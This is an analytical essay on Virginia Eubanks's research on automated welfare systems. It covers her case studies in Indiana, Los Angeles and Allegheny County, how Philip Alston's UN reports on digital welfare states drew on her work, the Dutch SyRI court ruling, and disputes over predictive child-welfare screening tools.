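# Virginia Eubanks's influence on research and policy about the digital welfare state

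## What did Virginia Eubanks argue, and how did the argument reach the public?

Virginia Eubanks (born 1972) is an American political scientist and journalist who studies what happens to poor people when governments use computers to run welfare programmes. Her best-known book, *Automating Inequality*, came out in January 2018. It is about the digital welfare state, in which digital data and software help determine who gets benefits and social services, whom officials check and whom they penalise.

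Eubanks joined the University at Albany, part of the State University of New York, in 2004, after earning a doctorate in science and technology studies. She first taught women's studies and moved to political science in 2018, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2021). Much of her early work took place off campus. She had assumed that the low-income women she worked with lacked access to technology, but they corrected her. Technology was "really ubiquitous" in their lives, she told Gizmodo, and many felt that it was watching or punishing them.

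In 2005 Eubanks co-founded two local groups, both of which lasted until 2015. The Popular Technology Workshops brought residents, organisers and academics together to research how technical systems affected their lives. Our Knowledge, Our Power was a welfare-rights organisation of more than 60 people on public assistance and their allies. One of its campaigns was for a bill to let welfare recipients count college courses towards their work requirements. Eubanks later helped found Our Data Bodies, a project with community groups in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles on how institutions collect and use poor residents' data.

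### The digital poorhouse

The argument of *Automating Inequality* begins long before computers, with the poorhouses where American towns and counties once housed destitute people. Conditions in many of them were bad enough to frighten others away from asking for help. Wykstra (2018), reviewing the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, dates the first poorhouse to Boston in 1662 and notes that they became common in the 1800s. The "scientific charity" movement followed later in that century. Its members wanted investigators to examine a family's morals before anyone gave it money. Eubanks retells the movement's history in *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, a November 2018 article in *Scientific American*. The reformers thought of bias as something that individual officials did on purpose. They tried to replace it with evidence, but built their own beliefs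 about race and worth into the evidence they gathered.

Eubanks thinks today's designers are repeating this mistake. Software may restrain a prejudiced caseworker, but prejudice can also enter when people choose the data and decide what the program should predict. "These systems don't actually remove that bias, they simply move it," she said in an interview for NPR's *'Automating Inequality'*.

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks uses the term "digital poorhouse" for automated systems that, she argues, continue the work of the nineteenth-century poorhouse by sorting, watching and deterring the poor. She calls the new data analytics "more evolution than revolution", though she says the digital version works faster, reaches more people and is harder to see because of its complexity. She dates it to the 1970s, when states brought in electronic databases and politicians turned against welfare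 rights. In 1973 nearly half of Americans below the poverty line received federal aid; a decade later the share was 30%. Because the databases and the cuts arrived together, we cannot tell from this fall how much each contributed.

She also argues that digital tools spare the people who run these systems, and the public that pays for them, from facing hard choices about the poor. Poorhouses put poverty out of sight, and digital tools, in the words of *Databite No. 106*, Data & Society's announcement of one of her talks, give the nation "the ethical distance it needs" to decide who eats and who has a home. Suppose a city has a handful of flats and tens of thousands of people without one. A caseworker who had to choose among them in person would find it close to unbearable, and might start asking why there were so few flats. If the city uses a score to choose, nobody has to feel responsible,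 and that question need not come up. Eubanks told NPR that she feared such systems were serving as "a kind of empathy override".

Administrators usually answer that they are doing triage because resources are short, and that since someone must rank the needy, it's better to rank them well. Eubanks replies that the shortage is a political decision. Triage makes sense after an earthquake, but she argues that poverty comes from exploitation and bad policy. In her view, a better ranking makes the shortage easier to live with for everyone except the people ranked lowest.

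### Indiana, Los Angeles and Allegheny County

Indiana is the most dramatic of the book's three cases. In 2006 the governor, Mitch Daniels, signed a $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies that included IBM to automate and privatise decisions about who could get food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Until then, each family had a caseworker in a local office that kept its papers. Under the contract, people applied online or by telephone, and about 1,500 state employees moved to private jobs in regional call centres. Workers there took the next task in a statewide queue, so no one knew a family's case from start to finish.

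Recipients had to send in all their paperwork again because the state had not digitised its old files. The call centre lost 283,000 faxed documents, according to a figure from *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the computer scientist Ernest Davis cites in SIAM News. One missing document or signature was enough for a refusal. The system could not distinguish honest mistakes from attempted fraud, and refusal letters gave the reason as "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility".

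Omega Young got a letter in the autumn of 2008 telling her to renew her Medicaid. She called the office to say she was in hospital with ovarian cancer, but the state cut her off for failure to cooperate. She also lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal. Six-year-old Sophie Stipes, whose Medicaid was keeping her alive, nearly lost it because her parents made a small paperwork error. In *Book Review*, for the London School of Economics, Russell-Prywata highlights Sophie's father's remark that his wife was unusually persistent and capable, and that people with fewer skills could not have managed.

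Indiana refused about one million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before. (Russell-Prywata writes that refusals doubled, but Eubanks's percentage implies a rise from roughly 650,000.) Error rates are better evidence than the number of refusals, which includes correct ones and covers a period that extended into a recession, when more people apply. Before the change, Indiana wrongly granted benefits in an estimated 4.4% of cases and wrongly denied them in 1.5%. By 2008 the combined error rate had risen from 5.9% to 19.4%, mostly because of wrongful denials. Eubanks partly blamed the contract, which made the call centres' response time a key measure of performance but did not measure the accuracy of their decisions. Daniels cancelled the contract in 2009, and the state and IBM spent years in court.

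Los Angeles is a different sort of case because, as Eubanks acknowledges, the new system was probably an improvement on haphazard arrangements that sometimes favoured whoever coped best with the process. In 2013 the county adopted coordinated entry, which surveys homeless people and ranks them for scarce housing by how vulnerable they are. The survey covers mental health crises, drug use and self-harm, and records the person's name, birth date and social security number. One program turns the answers into a score from 1 to 17, where 17 means most vulnerable, and a second looks for housing the person may be eligible for.

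Her first objection is that matching people to housing cannot make up for a shortage of homes. When she spoke to NPR, Los Angeles had 58,000 homeless people, three quarters of them without even a shelter bed. She quotes the lawyer Gary Blasi: "Homelessness is not a systems engineering problem, it's a carpentry problem." Her second objection is that everyone who wants a chance of housing has to answer the survey, and the system keeps their answers for years, though few get a home. People can be fined for sleeping in a park or leaving belongings on a pavement. Those who cannot pay may end up with a warrant, which gives the police a reason to search the databases. Eubanks presents this as a risk that the design creates, which is a weaker claim than that the police routinely do it.

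Her third case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016 to help screen reports of child maltreatment. The tool is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a future event is for a person or family. Most of those records come from public services, and richer families buy the equivalent help privately, so in Eubanks's phrase the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". The county disputes her account. The case matters to her thesis because Allegheny's officials were open and careful. If harm turned up only in places like Indiana, the obvious remedy would be more competent contractors.

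Davis did not think that the three cases settle how much of the harm comes from computers. He blamed Indiana's disaster on organisation, because the software there amounted to a web form and an ordinary database, and he saw no clear sign that the other two systems did worse than what they replaced. He still agreed more with Eubanks than with her opponents, and found "many grounds for skepticism" once he weighed lost privacy, the risk of arrest and the possibility of parents losing their children. Wykstra complained that Eubanks spends little time separating the effects of technology from those of human decisions, and does not say whether any version of the Allegheny tool would satisfy her. She guessed that Eubanks is making a different point, that software cannot make up for help that society declines to pay for.

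That is a good reading of the Los Angeles chapter, whose argument holds even if the software works well. It gives less support to the bolder claim that digital tools have made the treatment of the poor harsher. To establish that, one would want to compare the same stingy policy with and without the software, but Indiana changed its software, staffing and employer of record all at once. Three cases also can't show how common such failures are. Eubanks told NPR that she could have found three systems that worked well, but she wanted the view of the families subject to these systems, which she was not hearing in debates about fair algorithms. She did name one system she liked, mRelief in Chicago, which lets people check which benefits they might qualify for and then helps them apply.

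### Excerpts, reviews and reporting

Magazine excerpts brought the argument to people who hadn't read the book. *Harper's* printed one in January 2018 under the title "The Digital Poorhouse", *Wired* ran one about Allegheny County on 15 January, and *American Scientist* followed in March with one on homelessness. The *Wired* piece got the quickest response. A campaign group, the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, had attacked a favourable *New York Times Magazine* story about the same tool a week earlier. On 16 January it added an update to its *New York Times Magazine on predictive analytics in child welfare* (2018), saying that *Wired* "got right" everything the *Times* had got wrong. The group already opposed these models, so Eubanks gave it supporting material but didn't change its opinion. The county had published a rebuttal by the end of the month, and Eubanks (2018) answered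 it on 16 February.

Reviews were mostly positive. Liza Featherstone called the book "riveting" in the *New York Times*, and the technology researcher danah boyd ranked it with Barbara Ehrenreich's *Nickel and Dimed* and Matthew Desmond's *Evicted*, two well-known accounts of American poverty. Gillian Tett wrote about it in the *Financial Times* and Jacob Weisberg in the *New York Review of Books*. In the *Harvard Law Review* in April 2019, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts extended the argument to criminal justice, where she wrote that the features Eubanks had found in welfare offices were also spreading. These reviews come from a list on Eubanks's own website, which leans towards praise and quotes only Davis's compliments. The book won the McGannon Center Book Prize for 2018 and the Lillian Smith Book Award in 2019.

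Some reporters used her as a source on particular points. In July 2019 the news site MuckRock examined the Allegheny tool in *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, which described her book as "influential". The article quoted from her reply to the county, in which she asked officials to publish the weight the model gives each variable. MuckRock also based its doubts about the tool on other critics and an independent evaluation.

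She also appears as an interviewee in *Coded Bias*, a 2020 documentary by Shalini Kantayya that reached a large audience through Netflix. The film is mainly about facial recognition and the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who found that the software often failed on dark-skinned faces. Eubanks's interview introduced welfare systems to viewers who were watching for the material on facial recognition.

Eubanks kept reporting after the book. In October 2019, drawing on nine months of interviews and public records requests, she wrote in the *Guardian* about what she called zombie debts, money that American agencies said they had overpaid years earlier and now wanted back. Illinois was sending about 23,000 notices a year over food stamps and cash benefits, in cases going back as far as 1988. Iowa sent 20,000 about unemployment benefits in two months of 2018. For many families, the deadline to appeal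 had passed long ago, and if they did not pay, the state could have the federal government take the money from a tax refund or disability cheque.

Eubanks explains in *The Shakedown State* (2022) that the idea came from Australia. An Australian scheme nicknamed Robodebt estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing their earnings for the year by 26. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work, the formula would give them an income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, and the benefits would look like an overpayment. In her account of the United States, Eubanks was more careful about causes than in parts of the book. She separately blamed legislators, who since 1996 had lifted time limits on collecting such debts, and the digital tools that let agencies search further back in their files.

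### Teaching and lectures

Eubanks was teaching this material well before 2018. At Albany she taught "Popular Technology: Advocacy and Activism in an Age of IT" each spring from 2005 to 2007, while the community workshops of the same name were getting started. She also taught "Science, Technology and Social Justice" five times between 2006 and 2012. After returning from three years' leave, she taught "Class, Poverty, and Politics" in spring 2019 and twice in 2020. In July 2020 she helped run a book club on *Automating Inequality* for Albany's alumni and neighbours.

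Her lectures reached many more people. On 17 January 2018, two days after the *Wired* excerpt, she spoke at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, with the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. By September 2021 she had counted 91 public events for the book: 37 academic keynotes, 35 events in bookshops, libraries and community organisations, and 19 for governments, think tanks and industry. The Dutch House of Representatives invited her to a special hearing on 17 January 2019, where she gave a short talk and members of the various parties could ask her questions. That April she spoke in Little Rock at a conference on Medicaid with legal-aid lawyers and local advocates. On 14 November 2019 she lectured at Washington and Lee University, in a series run by its Mudd Center for Ethics. These events show that legislators and lawyers had the chance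 to hear her, but not whether they acted on what she said.

There is much less evidence of how other teachers use the book. North Idaho College chose it as the campus read for 2020 to 2022, and Eubanks gave online talks as part of the programme. *Algorithms and Social Justice*, a course that combines programming notebooks with social theory, lists it among its main books, alongside Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. Two examples are too few to show how widely universities assign it, but the second suggests that students tend to read Eubanks as one of a group of critics.

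### From an American argument to a global one

Farrar, Straus and Giroux published her latest book, the memoir *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving*, on 11 August 2026. She describes how she cared for her partner after attackers beat him near their home, and how they both developed post-traumatic stress disorder. *Automating Inequality* opens with her family's sudden loss of health insurance, and the memoir also includes suspended insurance among her troubles. Otherwise the memoir is about care and trauma, and the starred review in Kirkus Reviews treats it as a book about looking after someone with the disorder.

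She returns to welfare systems in *Not a Number*, a forthcoming oral history that she edited with Andrea Quijada, a media-justice organiser. Haymarket Books plans to publish it on 26 January 2027 with Voice of Witness, a nonprofit that makes books from the first-person accounts of people who have suffered injustice. Work on it began with a grant in 2021. Eubanks discussed it with the novelist Dave Eggers in San Francisco on 6 June 2024, at an event announced in HRE USA's *Voice of Witness* (2024). In November 2025 she lectured on it at the University of Pittsburgh, in the county whose screening tool she had criticised.

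The book will have sixteen narrators from nine countries: the United States, Colombia, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia, Australia, the United Kingdom, Spain and Finland. Kim and Kevin Stipes of Indiana, Sophie's parents, come first in the contents. Haymarket Books' *Not a Number*, the publisher's description, summarizes some of the others' stories. John Otajar, an old man in rural Uganda, could not get social benefits because administrators had recorded his birth date incorrectly. María Medina, in Colombia, lost health care and income support when a change to a classification algorithm meant she no longer counted as poor. Lucy, in England, had to attend child-protection hearings and bond with her toddler over Zoom during the pandemic.

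Otajar's problem is known in Uganda. *Social rights disrupted*, by CHRGJ, a human-rights centre at New York University, describes older people there who went without a state grant because of errors in the national identity register. The register had one man's birth date wrong by nine years.

These stories do not entirely fit the original theory. In 2018 Eubanks used American history to explain American software, but the county poorhouse cannot explain an identity register in Uganda. The stories must share something more general, perhaps that people can no longer reach an official with the power to notice a mistake and fix it. They also involve a wider range of technology. A wrong birth date or a hearing on Zoom involves no prediction, so the new book may cover risk scores less than readers of the first one expect.

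Wykstra's question about technology and policy also applies to a case in an extract that Voice of Witness (2022) printed in its magazine. In April 2017, Sara Peavey, of Albuquerque, found out at the front desk of her therapist's office that she no longer had Medicaid. She didn't remember getting a letter. Months later, after a suicide attempt, she argued her case by telephone from the back room of the shop where she worked, and learned that she earned about $13 a month too much to qualify. According to the magazine's introduction, an automated system removed her. But the income limit was a policy, and a clerk applying it by hand would also have had to refuse her. Automation may have added the lack of warning and a hearing at which she never met the people deciding her case.

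## How did United Nations reports on poverty use Eubanks's work?

Philip Alston, a law professor at New York University, cited Eubanks in three documents he wrote for the United Nations between December 2017 and October 2019. He was then the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on the subject. He praised her book highly but cited it in only a few footnotes, and got most of his material from interviews, written submissions and human rights law.

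### The visit to the United States

Alston toured the United States from 1 to 15 December 2017 and published a long statement on the last day. The full text is in Jadaliyya's *Statement on Visit to the USA* (2017). *Automating Inequality* was still a month from publication, but the statement already names Eubanks. Alston wrote that coordinated entry, which ranks homeless people for housing, had not had much study from a human rights point of view. In a footnote he named her "excellent book" as an important exception. (He or his staff had presumably seen an advance copy.)

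His eight paragraphs on coordinated entry otherwise come mainly from people he met in Los Angeles and San Francisco. The survey asked homeless people whether they did sex work or had ever stolen medication. A researcher who had interviewed people about it told him many felt they were giving up their right to privacy in return for their right to housing. A San Francisco group described mixed feelings about the millions of dollars going into technology that steered people towards housing that did not exist.

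Alston also asked about police access to the databases, which Eubanks had warned was possible. According to local officials, the police in Los Angeles could not search them. The head of the agency that ran the system said he was working on a policy to keep the police out, and the police department called its lack of access "unfortunate". Federal standards from 2004 let agencies share personal information with the police in some circumstances on a spoken request, without a warrant, so Alston concluded that access was "only one policy decision away". His findings support Eubanks's warning about the system's design, but suggest that what she feared had not yet happened.

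The full report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2018), followed in May 2018. To meet a strict word limit, Alston cut the eight paragraphs to one, which he put in a section on how American cities criminalise homelessness. He concentrated on the civil and political rights that the United States accepts, because it does not accept economic and social rights as full human rights. This may be why he mentions the intrusive survey before the shortage of homes, which was Eubanks's first objection.

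Alston cited Eubanks for two points. One was the cost of coordinated entry in Los Angeles, which she put at about $11 million for technology and extra staff, excluding housing and services. Alston used the figure to support the criticism that the system diverts money and attention from the lack of housing. But his report gives an official count of 55,188 homeless people in Los Angeles, so the sum comes to about $200 each, too little to house anyone for long. The criticism is more convincing about attention than about money.

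He also cited her chapter on Los Angeles for the criticism that the vulnerability scores are random. He gave no example or test of the scores, and he conceded that such systems might improve "reliability and objectivity".

The shorter version is also vaguer and more alarming about the police. In it, Alston wrote that many participants feared the police had access to their data, and that this fear "may well be justified". He left out the officials' assurances that the Los Angeles police had no access.

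Other passages resemble Eubanks's arguments but do not cite her. Alston relied on other sources, including submissions from advocacy groups, when he wrote that officials often treat poverty as a form of child neglect. He also called extreme poverty in a rich country "a political choice made by those in power". Eubanks says much the same about the shortage of housing, but anti-poverty campaigners often make this argument, so the resemblance doesn't show that he got it from her.

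### The 2019 report on digital welfare states

Seventeen months later, Alston (2019) examined digital welfare states around the world in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*. He submitted this report to the UN General Assembly, not to the Human Rights Council, which had received his report on the United States. He wrote it with Christiaan van Veen, who directed a project on the subject at New York University. Alston warned that governments risked "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia".

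Eubanks appears in three of the report's 119 footnotes. Alston gave her the most credit in the first. He complained that the effects of technology on welfare had received remarkably little attention, "with a few notable exceptions", and the first exception he named was *Automating Inequality*, which he called "pioneering work" on the United States. He also listed books by Cathy O'Neil and the legal scholar Khiara Bridges.

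Alston next cited Eubanks's book in a list of countries that use risk scoring in child protection. He also cited a paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and other researchers working on the Allegheny tool, and the *New York Times* article that had described the tool favourably. He didn't mention the serious disagreement among these sources, since he was only showing that such scoring exists.

He relied on Eubanks most in the third footnote. He wrote that risk scoring can "reinforce or exacerbate existing inequalities and discrimination", and his only source was a sentence from her *Wired* article: "Human bias is built in to the predictive risk model." He was using a sentence about one tool in Allegheny County to support a claim about risk scoring in general. A single good example would be enough, because he said only that scoring *can* have this effect. But the county had publicly rejected this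 example, and he should have said so.

Alston had many other sources. He received some 60 submissions from 34 countries, and about 30 of the footnotes refer to them. Twenty-two governments contributed, and the other submissions came from campaign groups, national human rights institutions, academics and individuals. He also consulted scholars and digital-rights groups at meetings in Berlin in February 2019 and at Princeton that April.

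A book can change how someone sees a subject and still get only one mention, so counting footnotes is a crude way to measure influence. Most of the report's evidence, however, could not have come from a book about three American systems. Alston's example of a failed system was in Ontario, which in 2014 began using software based on an IBM package to decide who could get social assistance. The province's auditor reported 1,132 cases of errors involving about 140 million Canadian dollars, and caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get people fair treatment. Alston did not mention the obvious American parallel, Indiana, where IBM had also been a contractor.

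### Shared arguments and Alston's additions

Alston and Eubanks both reject the idea that welfare technology simply follows from scientific progress. Alston concluded that the technology reflects "political choices made by humans", but cited no one for this. He also noted that governments had often cut welfare budgets and narrowed eligibility while they digitised, and argued that technology made these policies look neutral. Eubanks makes a similar argument about the American databases and cuts of the 1970s. Wykstra's complaint that Eubanks blurs the line between technology and human decisions therefore also applies to much of Alston's report.

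Alston relied on writers other than Eubanks for the history of surveillance. He wrote that it was "hardly an original observation" that the poor are watched more closely than other people. He cited the legal scholar Charles Reich, who wrote in 1965 that American welfare recipients faced controls that other citizens did not, and the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote ten years later about techniques for disciplining the poorer classes. The number of footnotes citing Foucault is the same as the number citing Eubanks. Alston did not use Eubanks's history of the poorhouse or her phrase "digital poorhouse".

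Alston's largest addition to Eubanks's work was human rights law. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which most countries have accepted, people have a right to social security. Alston could therefore cite a treaty as well as argue, as Eubanks does, that a system is unjust. He argued that technological requirements can make this right impossible or very difficult to exercise. In Britain in 2019, for example, 11.9 million people lacked the digital skills they needed for everyday life. He wanted governments to always keep a genuine alternative to the online system and to design digital services with the people who would use them.

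Companies are also much more prominent in Alston's account. He wrote that large technology firms operated in an "almost human rights-free zone" while designing and even running parts of the welfare state. In South Africa, a subsidiary of Net1 won the contract to deliver social grants, which went to about a third of the population. It collected recipients' fingerprints, and they received debit cards tied to bank accounts that Net1 provided with a partner bank. Fees and deductions from the grants then caused controversy. Alston wanted governments to require technology companies by law to respect human rights, and he criticized voluntary codes of ethics.

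He also covered technologies that are not central to any of Eubanks's three cases. Aadhaar, India's identity system, holds fingerprints and iris scans for more than 1.2 billion people, who need it to get benefits and subsidies. It can do harm without predicting anything because, as Alston pointed out, scanners often cannot read the fingerprints of people who have spent their lives in manual labour. India's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld Aadhaar in 2018, with some caveats, and treated the registration of biometric data as a minimal intrusion on privacy. Alston judged these systems by human rights law, but judges applying similar principles could disagree with him.

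Alston's report also covers Australia's Robodebt, and Eubanks published her article on zombie debts in the same month. She turned to identity registers later, in *Not a Number*. The range of countries in that book is closer to the range in Alston's report than to that in her first book on automated welfare.

Alston expected readers to call the report one-sided. He answered that digital welfare had plenty of "cheerleaders" and too few people urging caution. Eubanks gave NPR a similar reason for choosing her cases. That's a fair reason to write about failures, but it doesn't show how common they are. Seven human rights groups urged governments to follow his advice, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

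### The Dutch SyRI case

In September 2019 Alston wrote a brief for a Dutch court about System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. Municipalities, tax officials and welfare agencies could ask the social affairs minister to combine their records, including data on work, debts, benefits and health insurance. A foundation replaced people's names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and government analysts rechecked anyone who scored above a cut-off. The minister could then report that person to the authorities as worth investigating, and nobody had to tell them.

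Van Veen, whose project had helped with the brief, attended the hearing on 29 October and described it in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019). The judges asked why the state kept its risk indicators secret. Its lawyer replied that if claimants knew officials checked water use to find people who lied about living alone, they might leave their taps running. The judges then brought up Bloemendaal, a rich town, and asked why the number of people on benefits in a poorer area justified using SyRI there. The lawyer admitted that officials usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in such areas, and that the larger share of people on benefits was reason enough.

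The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Its reasoning was fairly narrow. The judges accepted that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud and could link files to do it, and they did not think that using SyRI only in poor districts was always unlawful. They objected that the law did not disclose the indicators or how the model worked, so people could not defend themselves against a risk report and the court could not tell whether the safeguards against bias were good enough.

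In their passage on discrimination, the judges noted that Alston, like a trade union federation, backed the claimants' argument that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. That argument helped to explain why transparency mattered, but the judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. They also refused to order the state to publish its risk models. Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020) reproduces a UN press release in which Alston called the ruling "a clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems. The claimants won, but the judgment left room for a similar system with better safeguards.

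Eubanks spoke at the Dutch House of Representatives in January 2019 and may have influenced how Alston thought about SyRI, but the dates make it doubtful that she influenced this judgment through him. The claimants had started their case on 27 March 2018. Alston heard about it at a strategy meeting in February 2019, according to *The SyRI Victory*, an account by the Digital Freedom Fund, which held the meeting. Rotterdam's mayor stopped the city's use of SyRI in July, two months before Alston's brief, after a local campaign. The brief may have helped, and IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* notes that UN officials rarely write to Dutch courts. But Dutch organisations had found the problem and gone to court without him.

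### The 2021 side event

On 15 February 2021, Eubanks moderated a panel that included van Veen, held alongside a session of the UN Commission for Social Development. ATD Fourth World, an organisation that works with people in poverty, hosted the panel and summarised it in *Behind the Screen* (2021). Eubanks told the audience that poor people often lacked access to digital tools, while the welfare and criminal justice systems had too much access to their personal information. Van Veen wanted governments to stop assuming that everything digital was better.

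Joongil Shin, a South Korean diplomat, was more hopeful. His government had spent decades building broadband networks and teaching people to use them, and by 2019 internet access had reached 91.7% of Koreans in vulnerable groups. Tammy Mayes, a parent activist from Britain, described what happened when family courts moved online during the pandemic. Some parents had such small screens that they could not tell who was on the call. In one case the connection kept failing, and the judge didn't know who was on the call either. Mayes wanted hearings held in person unless a child was in extreme danger and the court had to act quickly. Eubanks began work that year on *Not a Number*, in which Lucy's story concerns the same kind of hearing, so the panel may have been one place she came across the subject.

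## What part did Eubanks's work play in disputes over child-welfare prediction tools?

Eubanks's chapter on Allegheny County drew a formal rebuttal from the county and gave opponents of the county's screening tool something to cite. Outside Pittsburgh, it is hard to find a decision that depended on her work. A New Zealand minister stopped a similar project before *Automating Inequality* came out, and officials in Oregon and California did not mention the book when they explained why they had dropped their own projects. The federal inquiry into the Allegheny tool followed reporting by the Associated Press.

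### How the Allegheny tool works

The process starts when someone calls the county's hotline to report possible neglect. (Pennsylvania investigates physical and sexual abuse separately, and the AFST is not used in those cases.) The software gathers hundreds of items about the people involved from the county's data warehouse. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people. The records come from 29 areas of public service, including mental health care, drug treatment, jail and public benefits.

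The model then estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a proxy for harm, used because the county has a record of every removal but cannot directly measure the harm that children suffer. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing predictive risk models to support child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2019) gives foster care placement as the outcome, but the county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". If the model still predicts placement, the newer wording overstates what the score estimates.

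A call screener considers the score along with the allegation and decides whether to screen the report in, which means opening an investigation. A score above a set threshold means a "mandatory screen in", and an investigation follows unless a supervisor overrides it. According to an older county page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the score is not used for later decisions or shared beyond call screening. Families do not learn their scores.

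Before August 2016, screeners searched the records by hand, and the county had no rule for how much weight to give each item. When the county analysed their decisions, it found that they had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Because someone had to rank the old cases by risk first, these percentages measure how often screeners disagreed with the ranking. They don't establish that screeners missed children in danger or sent investigators to families who didn't need them. A screener may have had good reason to investigate a low-risk family if the caller described an emergency.

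Before launch, the county also asked two ethicists, Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, to review the design. They found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county endorsed their view that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using" it. This argument depends on the claim about accuracy, which here means how well the tool predicts removals.

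### The exchange of 2018

In its rebuttal of 31 January 2018, the county pointed out that it had invited Eubanks into the agency and said her piece contained "numerous inaccuracies". She replied to several of the county's objections on 16 February.

The county said she had unfairly described the AFST as targeting poor families. Eubanks responded by quoting Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data analysis office: "We definitely oversample the poor. All of the data systems we have are biased." Dalton had added that the data could still help protect children.

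Dalton's remark supports Eubanks's point that the county has records of public services but not of the help that richer families buy. However, screeners looked at the same lopsided records before 2016, and the AFST scores only families whom somebody has already reported. To show that the tool made things worse for poor families, Eubanks would have needed evidence that it gives those records more influence than the screeners did, which her reply does not include.

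Eubanks found a useful figure in the county's statement, which she read as saying that receiving public services raised the scores of 55% of families. She said this left them "disproportionately vulnerable" to investigation. If she was right about the figure, services lowered the score or made no difference for the other 45%, so a benefits record doesn't always count against a family. The 55% figure also doesn't show how much each score rose or whether the rise mattered. A small rise means little to a family with a low score, but it could push another family over the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

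Eubanks and the county also disagreed about the word "automatically". Eubanks had written that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation, and the county called this false because a supervisor can step in. She answered that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless someone stops it. The county's own phrase, "mandatory screen in", supports her description of the default. The county was right that supervisors could still override it, and the important question is how often they did. Eubanks worried that they would soon have less freedom to do so, because the *New York Times Magazine* had reported that the county planned to restrict overrides.

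Her argument about errors is weaker. The county acknowledged that 30% of the cases with the highest scores are, in Eubanks's words, "thrown out as baseless". She called this an unacceptable rate of error and contrasted it with the magazine's statement that the tool was 90% accurate. But the model predicts removal over two years, while an investigator decides whether the present allegation has any basis. A family may be at high risk even if the current report about them is wrong. We would also need to know how often investigators dismiss other cases. If they dismiss 60% of those with low scores, 30% is a sign that the model sorts cases fairly well. The 90% figure is no more informative by itself. If courts remove one child in ten, a model that always predicts "no removal" will be right 90% of the time. Eubanks had a stronger case for asking the county to publish fuller information about errors,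 since a needless investigation is a serious matter for the family.

Her last complaint was that the county had published the list of variables but not their weights. She had asked for the weights, and the county and the developers had refused. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a given variable raises or lowers a score. Her request was a reasonable one to make of a public body, but the weights might not have settled the argument about poverty, because many of the variables are correlated. Receiving food stamps could lower a family's score while other records common among poor families raise it. In that case, the best test is to run the model with and without all of these variables.

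It is unclear whether the county ever agreed to disclose the weights. According to MuckRock, an outside evaluation in 2018 found that people involved with the project "overwhelmingly applauded" the county's efforts at openness. The developers told the AP in 2023 that they make their models public, according to Beaver County Radio. But ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, from the end of that year, quotes Richard Wexler, head of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, complaining that agencies list the data points and "don't tell you how much each data point weighs".

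Wexler had continued the local argument in a letter of 20 March 2018, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Many problems with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2018), which attacked the tool in response to a favourable article in the same newspaper. The paper printed a reply three days later. An opinion piece in Youth Today relied on Eubanks more openly, citing her "devastating critique" as proof that the AFST automates bias. It also warned that the county was considering scoring every child at birth.

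The county pressed on and introduced a second version of the AFST in December 2018, crediting an independent evaluation and its own commitment to improvement. It also developed Hello Baby, a separate programme for families with newborns that has its own predictive risk model. Two more outside reviewers examined the plans, and the county's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) describes the changes it made. Eubanks may have led officials to take more care to invite criticism early, but they had commissioned an ethics review of the AFST before she published anything about it.

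### New Zealand

Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team that designed the AFST, works in New Zealand, where the dispute began earlier than in Pittsburgh. *Not on My Watch!* (Ballantyne, 2021) describes the government's plan to test a model that would give every newborn in the country a risk score. ANZSOG's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), a teaching case for public officials, begins with a 2014 briefing paper that explained the plan to Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development.

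The paper proposed an observational study in which researchers would calculate scores at birth for a group of children and then see which of them came to harm. Tolley took this to mean that officials would suspend child protection for these children to find out whether the model was right. According to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by the Algorithm*, the ministry had not intended this. But Tolley ordered an immediate stop, and in 2015 she gave the proposal to the media with her annotations, more than two years before Eubanks's book was published.

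Dare, who later reviewed the AFST, did an ethical analysis of the New Zealand model in 2012 under contract to the ministry. He complained that nobody had tried to substantiate the minister's concerns and that people had latched on to "misleading rhetoric". He wanted child protection policy to rest on research, because experience and anecdote lead people astray.

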